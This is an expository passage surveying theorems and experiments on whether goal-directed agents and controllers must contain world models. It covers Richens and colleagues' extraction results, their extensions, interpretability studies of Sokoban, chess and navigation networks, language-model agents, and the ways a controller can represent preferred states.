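Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. We want to find this figure from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left now, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open at most k times
- turn right now, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open more than k times

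The robot can always get back to the door and has no deadline, so its first turn matters only because it commits the robot to one of the alternatives. We then repeat the question for different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
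| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. If the door opened on half of all pushes, it would switch at k = 5. With only ten pushes the estimate is coarse, since a perfect agent would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More pushes narrow the range. The robot never has to touch the door, because we need only its first move for each goal.

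An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With δ = 0.1, the robot may choose the worse alternative only if its chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. No row in the table comes that close, so the robot must still switch at 3. With δ = 0.5, it could choose either alternative at k = 2 and k = 3, and the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

### How accurate is the recovered model?

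Theorem 1 generalises this example. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate read from the agent's choices has an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof starts from the value of k at which the agent switches. Given the agent's failure rate, the number of successes is k or less with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and k or more with at least the same probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, k must therefore be within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes. Dividing by the number of attempts gives the formula. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (push the door, then get the right result) and the opening move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

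The table gives the bound for P = 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 501 (250 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

Depth matters more than reliability here. An agent with a 90% failure rate at depth 501 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 51. Even keeping the failure rate down to 90% is hard on goals this deep. An agent that falls 1% short of the best possible chance at each of 501 sub-goals has less than 1% of the best possible chance overall, a failure rate above 99%.

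The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, it guarantees an estimate only to within 0.7 percentage points when the agent has δ = 0.1 at depth 501. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need only learn a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about a controller that must avoid rare accidents, since the controller could be badly wrong about those events and still meet the theorem's conditions.

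### Agents that look one step ahead

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. This could mean that myopic agents don't need a model, or only that the proof doesn't work for them. Theorem 2 confirms the first explanation for goals that an agent must achieve at the next step. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

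The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so every policy is optimal for one-step goals. Whatever a myopic agent does, an observer can't rule out that it is in such an environment, where any particular transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

Suppose our robot always pushes rather than pulls when asked to have the door open at the next step. We learn that pushing works at least as well as pulling, but not how often either works. Both might work 1% of the time, or 99%. To choose well, the robot has to know which action is best for each one-step goal, but it doesn't need to know how likely each action is to work.

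### Testing the extraction procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. They used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most 5 next states. The agents explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. For each length of exploration, they trained ten agents on different histories, extracted a model from each agent's choices, and compared it with the real environment. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

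| Steps of exploration | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 100% and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. Here n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. The error bound in Theorem 1 scales the same way with depth when the worst-case failure rate is fixed.

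But each agent in this experiment built an explicit transition model from its exploration and planned with it, although the extraction procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one, but it provides no evidence about whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

In the table, raising the depth from 10 to 600 barely reduces the error for agents with only 500 steps of experience. This suggests that the procedure recovers the agent's own beliefs, so deeper questions cannot help much when those beliefs are wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. The model is guaranteed to be accurate only if the agent also succeeds in the real environment.

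### A long horizon is not enough

The word "horizon" is misleading here because depth counts sub-goals, not time. A robot told to eventually reach the roof has a goal of depth 1, even if the trip takes a year. A goal of pushing a door ten times might take 20 seconds and have a depth of 21.

A long horizon alone does not require an agent to know anything about its environment. In the environments that the theorem covers, an agent that acts at random will eventually reach every state with probability 1, so it is optimal for every goal of the form "eventually reach this state". An agent that can't randomise could do the same by working through every possible sequence of actions.

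The tank's regulator has a long horizon in the ordinary sense, since its objective adds up penalties forever. But it has only one goal, and its whole policy is the number 0.618. The extraction procedure can't be applied to it because the procedure depends on varying the goal.

If the regulator's setpoint is adjustable, the best action is 0.618 × (setpoint − level) for every setpoint, so watching it pursue a thousand setpoints reveals no more than watching it pursue one. Goals that change the trade-offs reveal more. Suppose the owner can announce a new penalty on pumping, r, each morning. In the three tanks described earlier, a litre raises the level by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cm, but the best gain was 0.618 in each because their owners had different penalties. If all three owners announce r = 1, the best gains are 0.78, 0.62 and 0.50. A controller that is optimal for every announced penalty must therefore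 treat the three tanks differently, and its responses reveal how far a litre moves the level.

Having a variety of goals plays the same role as Wentworth's condition that, for any two beliefs, a regulator must face a decision that separates them. In larger environments, the optimal policy for a single goal contains very little information about the environment. For example, the formula from Harwood, Faustino and Altair gives 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities.

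One could object that the goals in the proof are chosen to test whether the agent knows the probabilities. Choosing between a bet on at most three openings and a bet on more than three requires information about the door, and an agent that always chooses correctly obviously has that information in some form. *What Capable Agents Must Know* accepts this description. It calls the goals bets and concludes that a family of tasks forces an agent to have only the structure that those tasks test. A cleaning robot that never has to weigh the odds of the door opening three times in ten may do its job well without knowing them.

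Richens and colleagues describe the same fact more optimistically. Their proof needs only a small set of either-or goals, and they think it likely that many other sets of simple tasks would also work. If so, an agent could acquire enough knowledge for any task by learning a few simple ones. They leave identifying these sets to future work, so it is still unknown whether any particular agent's ordinary range of jobs is varied enough.

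### What does it mean for a policy to contain a model?

The theorem shows that a policy and its goals together determine the transition probabilities. By that standard, even the bare multiplier can contain a model, because an engineer who knows the rest of the problem can work out from its gain how far a litre moves the level. But the multiplier does not use this fact to plan.

The same is true of much more capable agents. Suppose a designer calculates the best action for every history and every goal up to some depth, and stores the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in the table satisfies Theorem 1, and the procedure recovers an accurate model from it. But the agent makes no predictions and compares no actions. If someone changed one entry, the others would stay the same, so the agent's choices would no longer fit any single probability, whereas changing a probability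 inside an agent that plans would change all the choices that depend on it.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. The agent need not have what this reference calls a queried model, and its transition model may be spread over the whole policy rather than held in one part. The conference proceedings list the paper as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, but the other version's title has "contain" in place of "need", and "contain" is closer to what they proved.

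Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right in the sense that any training method that produces such an agent, including a model-free one, must extract enough information from the environment to determine its transition probabilities. But the theorem doesn't show that model-free training must fail, or that designers should build in an explicit model. Richens and colleagues favour explicit models for further reasons, such as needing less data and being easier to inspect.

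The result is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem, which counts even a constant policy as a model. Richens and colleagues require the policy to determine numbers that one can check against the real environment, a test that the doorstop and the stuck switch fail.

### Agents that act at random

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption but requires a failure rate below 50%. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success. It would toss the same coin for every door, so nothing could be learned from its choices.

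Below 50%, the observer looks for where the agent's preference changes from mostly right to mostly left. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for deterministic agents. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 501, the bound is 0.046 instead of 0.033. Cifuentes interprets the difference as a trade-off in which an agent can replace some of its knowledge with chance.

Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals that list every order in which, for example, three openings could occur among ten pushes, which means 120 different sequences. The new goals have only two alternatives, such as "the door opens once" and "the door stays shut s times in a row". Our door has a 0.30 chance of opening once, a 0.34 chance of staying shut three times in a row, and a 0.24 chance of staying shut four times in a row. A perfect agent therefore prefers three shuts to one opening,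 but one opening to four shuts. These two choices place the probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318. Asking about two openings as well narrows the range to between 0.295 and 0.318. The error with these goals falls roughly as log(n)/n, which is faster than in Theorem 1, though the agent's failure rate must again be below 50%.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* covers agents of uneven competence, like those in the experiment. It replaces the worst-case failure rate with the average over the goals used in the procedure, and it also allows random choices. Apart from a small correction, two terms then limit the recovered model's average error. One shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and the other is proportional to the average failure rate. This helps explain why the experiment worked with agents that failed completely on some goals. But the second term doesn't shrink with depth, so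 an agent that is mediocre on average need not have an accurate model, however deep its goals are.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Most real controllers have incomplete measurements, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. Cifuentes proved that the result for random policies still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

To see how such an agent succeeds, imagine our robot in complete darkness, unable to tell whether it is at the door or whether the door has opened. It uses its first turn to choose an alternative, then moves and pushes at random forever. In time it will have pushed the door ten times, and it achieves the goal if the door opened the right number of times for that alternative, even though it never finds out. Only the first move requires any knowledge. The extension therefore also shows that the goals in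 the original theorem's proof test whether an agent knows the odds, not whether it can find its way around.

Cifuentes names two changes that could break the result. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent that always observes the same thing has nothing to learn. And if the agent is penalised for taking longer, moving at random is no longer optimal, so the proof fails and the theorem might too. Controllers that minimise accumulated deviation face this penalty, since every step away from the setpoint adds to the total.

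*What Capable Agents Must Know* avoids the first problem by defining its bets in terms of future observations, which is how it reaches its conclusion about memory. But an agent's bets may not reveal the probabilities. Suppose a box will show either an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones, and zeros are more likely. The best bet on any event is the same whether the chance of zeros is 60% or 90%, so an observer who saw an agent place every such bet would learn only that the chance is above 50%.

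The solution is to offer the agent a lottery with known odds as the alternative. If the agent prefers betting on zeros to a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, but prefers a lottery with a 75% chance to that bet, it puts the chance of zeros between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices determine the probability of zeros to within 5 percentage points.

### Competence in some places and not others

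Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest published criticism of Theorem 1's assumptions in *World Models in Pieces*. They argue that no realistic agent has a single failure rate that holds for all goals. They prove that if an imperfect agent's actions depend only on the present state and the goal, then for any threshold below 100%, its failure rate will exceed that threshold on some sufficiently deep goal. This happens because small shortfalls multiply, as in the example of the agent that loses 1% at each sub-goal.

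This criticism affects the claim by Richens and colleagues that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an arbitrarily accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The claim is true if the failure rate stays fixed as depth grows. But a given imperfect agent's failure rate may approach 100% with depth, and the bound then improves more slowly or not at all. The criticism doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns a particular depth and allows the agent to use its whole history.

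Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time. They construct goals whose difficulty depends only on the probability of that transition, and check whether the agent's choices on those goals are consistent with a failure rate of δ, which must be below 50%. For a transition that passes, the error of the estimate is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In the test at n = 100, the new bound averaged 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for Theorem 1. This advantage depends on a small failure rate and a moderate depth. The new bound's second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the bound never falls below 0.031, and Theorem 1 is tighter beyond a depth of about 530.

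The certification step also requires the true probability or a good independent estimate of it, which Lu and colleagues suggest getting from a simulator or recorded data. Their method is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a test environment, but not for learning about an environment nobody has measured. They found much smaller errors for certified transitions than for uncertified ones, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the filter had used the true probabilities to decide which transitions to certify.

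A separate demonstration, in a maze with 625 states, is more informative about planning. The maze had a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When asked to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model it had built from limited exploration. The results show that an agent's model can be good enough for one long task but useless for another in the same environment.

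*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that take their goals in ordinary language. These agents must have partial models, which cover the states and actions that matter for achieving what users ask. In tabletop robotics tasks, search with partial models covered fewer actions at each step and earned higher rewards than search with full models. So a controller with many goals needs to know how its environment works, but that knowledge may not need to be complete.

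### Agents that must cope with changed environments

The theorems so far vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), instead considers an agent with one goal whose environment is changed, for instance by holding one variable at a fixed value. It proves that an agent that does well enough under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what influences what. Intuitively, an agent can compensate for a disruption only if it knows which variables affect the outcome, which variables affect those, and so on.

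Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a boiler's state consists of its steam pressure and the reading on its gauge, and both change within the same time step. To pursue any goal in the normal boiler, an agent needs only the probability of each combination of pressure and reading after each action. Those probabilities are usually the same whether pressure moves the gauge or the gauge moves the pressure. But if the gauge jams, the agent has to know which causes the other. If it thinks the gauge controls the pressure, it will expect the pressure to stay constant while the gauge is stuck.

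In both theorems, the agent receives its goal or a description of the change as an input, but a controller often has to discover a change for itself. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies an agent that must work in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose a controller may be connected to a tank with a normal pump or to one whose pump is wired backwards. If the level is 1 cm too high, the sensor gives the same reading in both tanks, but they need opposite commands. A controller that does well in both tanks must therefore remember something about how the level responded to earlier commands.

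Yamin and colleagues prove that the difference in memory must be large if the agent is nearly optimal and the wrong action is costly. They measure the difference on a scale from 0, where the memory contents have the same distribution in both environments, to 1, where they never overlap. Suppose that, in each environment, the agent's total shortfall is a tenth of the smallest loss that always choosing wrongly at that point would cause. Then the difference must be at least 0.8.

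This requires the memory to distinguish the two tanks, but not to describe them. One bit can record which way the pump is wired, and the controller could use that bit to choose between two fixed gains. To extract a transition model from the memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a set of goals about the next state. They add these goals specifically to test what the agent can predict. An agent that acts well for its usual goals may not meet this condition.

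## Do agents trained without a model build one anyway?

Recovering a transition model from an agent's choices doesn't show whether the agent has a working model inside it. An agent with a single goal might acquire a model because it is useful, even though no theorem requires one. Researchers have looked for such models in trained neural networks. A network computes its output through layers of numbers called activations. Model-free training doesn't supply a model, so any model inside the network must have formed during training.

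### Three ways to test for a model

One test is to decode a feature of the environment's state, such as the position of a box, from the network's activations. The decoder, called a probe, must be simple and must outperform one that sees only the raw input, as in Li and colleagues' definition of a learned model. Even if the probe succeeds, the network might not use the information. Richens and colleagues point out that this research relies partly on the researcher's labels, which can make it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. Also, a probe for the present state tests for a state estimate, not a transition model.

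Altering the activations, as in the sentiment neuron example, tests whether the network uses the information. A negative result is less informative, because the network may store the same information in several places. Richens and colleagues also warn of circularity, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

A coherence test uses only a network's outputs to check whether they fit a single environment. For example, if two routes lead to the same street corner, the outputs should allow the same turns from there after either route. The test can reveal a faulty model even when the network performs well. But it can't locate the fault, and a network may also fail the test because it uses a good model badly.

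### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest evidence that model-free training can produce a model comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained on 250 million steps of the game. The network keeps some activations from one step to the next and does three rounds of computation before each move.

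For each square, the researchers probed the network for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the activations for its own square and had just 160 parameters, but it did far better than a probe that received the raw board. The combined answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before moving, the decoded routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still searching.

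To test whether the routes affected what the network did, they built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the player to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. They altered the network's activations to mark the short way as "never" and to give a direction for the start of the long way. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long way, and how often it did so after alterations of similar size in random directions in activation space.

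| Layer altered | Player takes the long way | Same, random alteration | Box takes the long way | Same, random alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The researchers supplied only the first direction of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. This is good evidence that it contains plans and acts on them. But a plan is a list of future moves, and a network can have one without a general rule for how moves change the environment.

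In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found something close to such a rule in the weights of a network with the same design. Some groups of activations, called path channels, each stand for one direction of movement. If the "right" channel is high at a square, a box there will go right. The weights between channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. A path to the right grows into the next square on the right, where a push would put the box. Walls add negative values that stop the path. These values can spread back along it and erase a dead end, so that another route can form.

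Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still caused a 41.3% drop. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the weights as part of a learned transition model, which seems right because the weights capture what a push does on any square, separately from where the targets are. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. The network also builds and discards routes before it acts, which comes close to querying its model.

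The network's design probably helped it learn to plan. It applies the same small pattern of weights around every square, which suits a game where things move one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess

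Chess networks provide similar evidence, though how they learned complicates it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations, but they tested the network alone. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

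A probe of the network's activations could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy. To see whether the network used this information, the researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly changed position with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. Copying the activations for the square where the move after next would land had an unusually large effect, lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. The network also has 78 components whose connections between squares resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, so they look like parts of a transition model.

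*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' turns, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The network also represented alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares needed for one line, the network often switched to the other. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but altering the activations on the squares involved in those replies had no clear effect. Either the network does not use this information or it uses it indirectly, in a way the method misses.

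Leela's network did not strictly learn without a model. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network was trained to match the distribution of moves explored by a tree search, which simulates the game. Because the network learned to imitate the results of planning, it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results that reward alone can produce a model.

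Sandmann and colleagues also found that a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They read off the move favoured at each of the network's 15 layers. Using filters like those of the earlier study, they collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not, and 23,601 that the network solved. The evidence of look-ahead was much the same in both groups. In 97% of the failures, the part of the network that estimates winning chances gave a higher estimate for the correct move than for the move the network chose.

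The failures seem to come from a learned preference for safe play. In 87% of them, the correct solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Altering the activations to counter this preference led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. A network can therefore contain a good model and still choose a bad action.

### Good directions from an impossible map

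A network can also perform well with a poor model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each network received a starting point and a destination and had to produce the turns without ever having seen a map.

The usual test checks whether each predicted move is legal, but this can be very easy to pass. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, and can choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The test can also miss differences between states that matter only many moves later.

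Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the network should accept the same continuations after both. They called this compression and scored it from 0 to 1. They also tested how well the network navigated when random detours replaced some of its turns.

| Routes used in training | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a probe | Compression score | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, detours at 10% of turns |
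|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But it rarely treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, and it was almost useless once detours took it off its usual routes. The probe could decode the intersection for all three networks, so the probe's results didn't reveal these failures.

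The researchers also tried to draw a map from the random-walk network's directions. It included streets that had impossible orientations or would need flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from the true map's directions, with errors added at the same rate, was much more accurate, so occasional mistakes don't explain the result. Still, the network handled detours well. Varied experience gave it a model good enough to recover from mistakes, though not a fully coherent one.

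### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's knowledge carries over to related tasks. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers.

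They repeated this search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they used a predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities. *From Kepler to Newton (2026)* examines why gravitational forces fail to emerge in such networks.

The network still had a model of some kind, since it could predict how orbits continue, as Kepler could before Newton explained them. But it lacked a description of the present state that was useful for other questions. Its training data also contained no actions. A controller deciding when to fire a spacecraft's engine would need to predict how the orbit changes in response, and nothing in this network's training required it to learn that.

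The same study suggests that networks keep the distinctions their task requires. The researchers trained a network to predict the next move in the board game Othello, then trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Across several network designs, those whose learning reflected the real board more closely also did better on new tasks about the board, even where all the networks were good at their original task.

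### Language-model agents

Language models can accept goals stated in ordinary words, so they are closer to the many-goal agents that the theorems describe. Recent studies have tested whether they keep track of their environment, whether they can predict the effects of actions, and whether better predictions lead to better actions.

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (June 2026), Song and Cai gave agents tasks such as moving objects between rooms and containers. The agents kept a written record of the environment, which the researchers compared with the true state at every step. On the object-moving task, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had 5 things to track and always failed with 20 or more. Across three environments and two models, in failed runs near the limit of what the agents could track, the record went badly wrong before the first invalid action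 in 71–78% of cases, typically two steps before. The invalid action came first in at most 3%.

This supports the idea that long tasks need a good state estimate. However, the agents chose their actions by reading the record, so errors in it were bound to affect those actions. Both models were also small. *Ask the World Before Acting (2026)* describes a remedy. Agents pick out doubtful entries in their record and check them against the environment, much as an ordinary controller uses feedback. This substantially improved the accuracy of the record at the end of a task.

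An agent can have the right information and still fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the model gpt-oss-20b in a 9 × 9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes decoded with 100% accuracy whether it held the key, which is less impressive because the prompt included that fact. After reasoning, its position was harder to decode, yet its actions agreed better with the decoded information. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still tried to go that way.

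Altering the language model's activations gave only limited control over its actions. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision gave much more control, and the action usually followed the new text. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, altering the decoded plan reliably changed the route. Perhaps the language model's working plan is mostly in its text, or perhaps the researchers altered the wrong activations.

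*From Word to World (2025)* reports strong evidence that language models can act as transition models by simulating text-based environments, but their reliability depends on how varied their experience is and how complex the environment is. A coherent simulation can still be wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds (2026)* found that a language model prompted to act as an environment may produce a false result for an action and then stay consistent with it. Agents succeeded more often in these simulations than in the real environments, and many plans that worked in simulation failed when the researchers replayed them in the real environments.

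If a good transition model helps an agent act, training the agent to predict better should improve its results. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) proposes rewarding a language model for predicting what it will observe after each action. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked where the gains come from. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three ways: with the true next observations, with real observations taken from the wrong moments, and with rewards decided by coin flips. The table gives results for household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. In the third column, the agent saw a list of possible actions, and in the last column it did not.

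| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed, with list | Tasks completed, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrong observations | 27% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training on wrong observations made the model's predictions much worse but preserved most of the gain in completed tasks. Without the list, agents trained on wrong observations completed more tasks than those trained on true ones. After training, the agents considered more alternatives, repeated themselves less and issued fewer commands that the environment couldn't carry out. With the list, the share of steps without a successful command fell from 63% to between 14% and 20% in these three conditions. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better habits rather than better knowledge of the environment.

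A model trained to write wrong predictions may still contain correct knowledge that it uses when choosing actions, and the table shows only what it wrote. The results show that an agent's success doesn't always match the accuracy of its stated predictions, but they don't rule out an internal model. What the agent learns to predict may also matter. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction (2026)* trained agents on questions they had raised themselves about the environment, whose answers could change their next action. This beat ordinary next-observation training by up to 6.3 percentage points.

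### Do the findings fit the theory?

The Sokoban network has only one kind of goal, and some of its pushes can't be undone, which violates an assumption of Richens and colleagues' theorem. No theorem discussed so far requires it to have a transition model, yet it seems to have learned part of one. This is consistent with the theorems, which show when an agent must have a model but don't rule one out in other cases. A likely reason for learning one is that every level has a different layout, so the network can't rely on a memorised route. The water tank's controller could use a single gain because its task was the same every time. In Sokoban, varied layouts may have the same effect as varied goals in the theorem.

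The network trained on shortest routes does not contradict the theorem, even though it usually found the best route with an incoherent map. It could receive about 21 million combinations of start and destination, but "reach this destination" is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The network also failed after detours. Memorised routes would be less useful to an agent that has to visit many places in a specified order, from wherever it happens to be.

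The language-model experiments test the theorem less directly. Their agents had varied tasks, but the agents in Che and colleagues' study completed only about a third of theirs at best, and the tasks did not require agents to weigh the probabilities of particular transitions. Song and Cai's results fit the narrower claim that success on long tasks depends on tracking the state, but Che and colleagues' results suggest that not every gain in success reflects a better transition model.

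An agent can also know more than its choices show. Richens and colleagues accept that their procedure may miss a model if the agent plans badly with it, and that probes might find the model in that case. In the puzzles Leela failed, for example, the network's middle layers had found the winning line, but someone who saw only the quiet move it played would conclude that it had missed the line.

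## How must a controller represent the states it prefers?

The moves of the chess network Leela depended on both its knowledge of the game and a learned preference for safe play. Every controller favours some states over others, but it does not need to store a description of the states it favours. The table lists six forms that a preference can take.

| Form of preference | What the controller stores | What changes for a new preferred state | What choosing an action requires |
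|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the mechanism | Nothing separate | The mechanism | Only the mechanism |
| Reference signal with a comparator | One number | That number | A rule that turns the deviation into an action |
| Penalty function | A score for each state | The scores | A transition model, or trials |
| Value function | The total penalty to expect from each state | The whole function | A one-step prediction, unless it also scores actions |
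| Goal given as input | A policy that covers many goals | Only the input | Nothing more, if the policy covers the goal |
| Preferred distribution of observations | A probability for each observation | The probabilities | Usually a model that predicts observations |

### A preference without a setpoint

The Watt governor regulated the speed of steam engines. Its spindle turns in proportion to the engine's speed. As the engine speeds up, two balls on hinged arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the engine's speed still depends weakly on its load, although textbooks often present the governor as keeping the speed constant.

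Suppose, with invented numbers, that the linkage produces

valve opening (%) = 220 − 2 × speed (rpm)

and that the engine runs steadily when the valve opening equals the load. With a load of 20, it settles at 100 rpm, and with a load of 30, at 95 rpm. We could take either speed as the setpoint, because the formula can be written as 20 + 2 × (100 − speed) or as 30 + 2 × (95 − speed). Both describe the same piece of metal. The angle of the arms correlates with the engine's speed, but no part of the governor holds a preferred speed to compare it with. To make the engine run faster, someone has to alter the mechanism. If a longer linkage changes 220 to 240, for example, the engine settles at 110 rpm under a load of 20.

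### Changing the setpoint

A cruise control stores its preferred speed as a separate signal. Gary Cziko's chapter *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes how pressing the "set" button gives the system an electrical signal that represents the car's speed at that moment. The comparator then subtracts the sensed speed from this reference signal.

The reference has to be in the same units as the sensor's signal. If someone replaced a thermostat's Celsius sensor with a Fahrenheit one and left the stored setpoint at 20, the thermostat would let the room cool to about −7 °C. In the online discussion *without models*, the sceptic about models in controllers granted that a thermostat's reference input could be called a model of its dial's position. But this model is trivial, and it represents the temperature someone asked for, not how the room behaves.

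The water tank shows what a separate reference is good for. Its level follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the controller uses the rule

u = −k(x − x*)

where x* is the setpoint. With k = 0.618, suppose the owner raises the setpoint from 4 cm to 7 cm. The level goes from 4 to 5.85, 6.56 and 6.83 cm over the next three steps. The controller needs no new gain and no practice.

Suppose another controller has learned by trial and error, for a setpoint of 4 cm, whether to add a litre, remove a litre or do nothing at each whole-centimetre level from 0 to 10. It stored only the action for each level.

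| Level (cm) | Action learned for a setpoint of 4 | Best action for a setpoint of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Add | Add |
| 4 | Nothing | Add |
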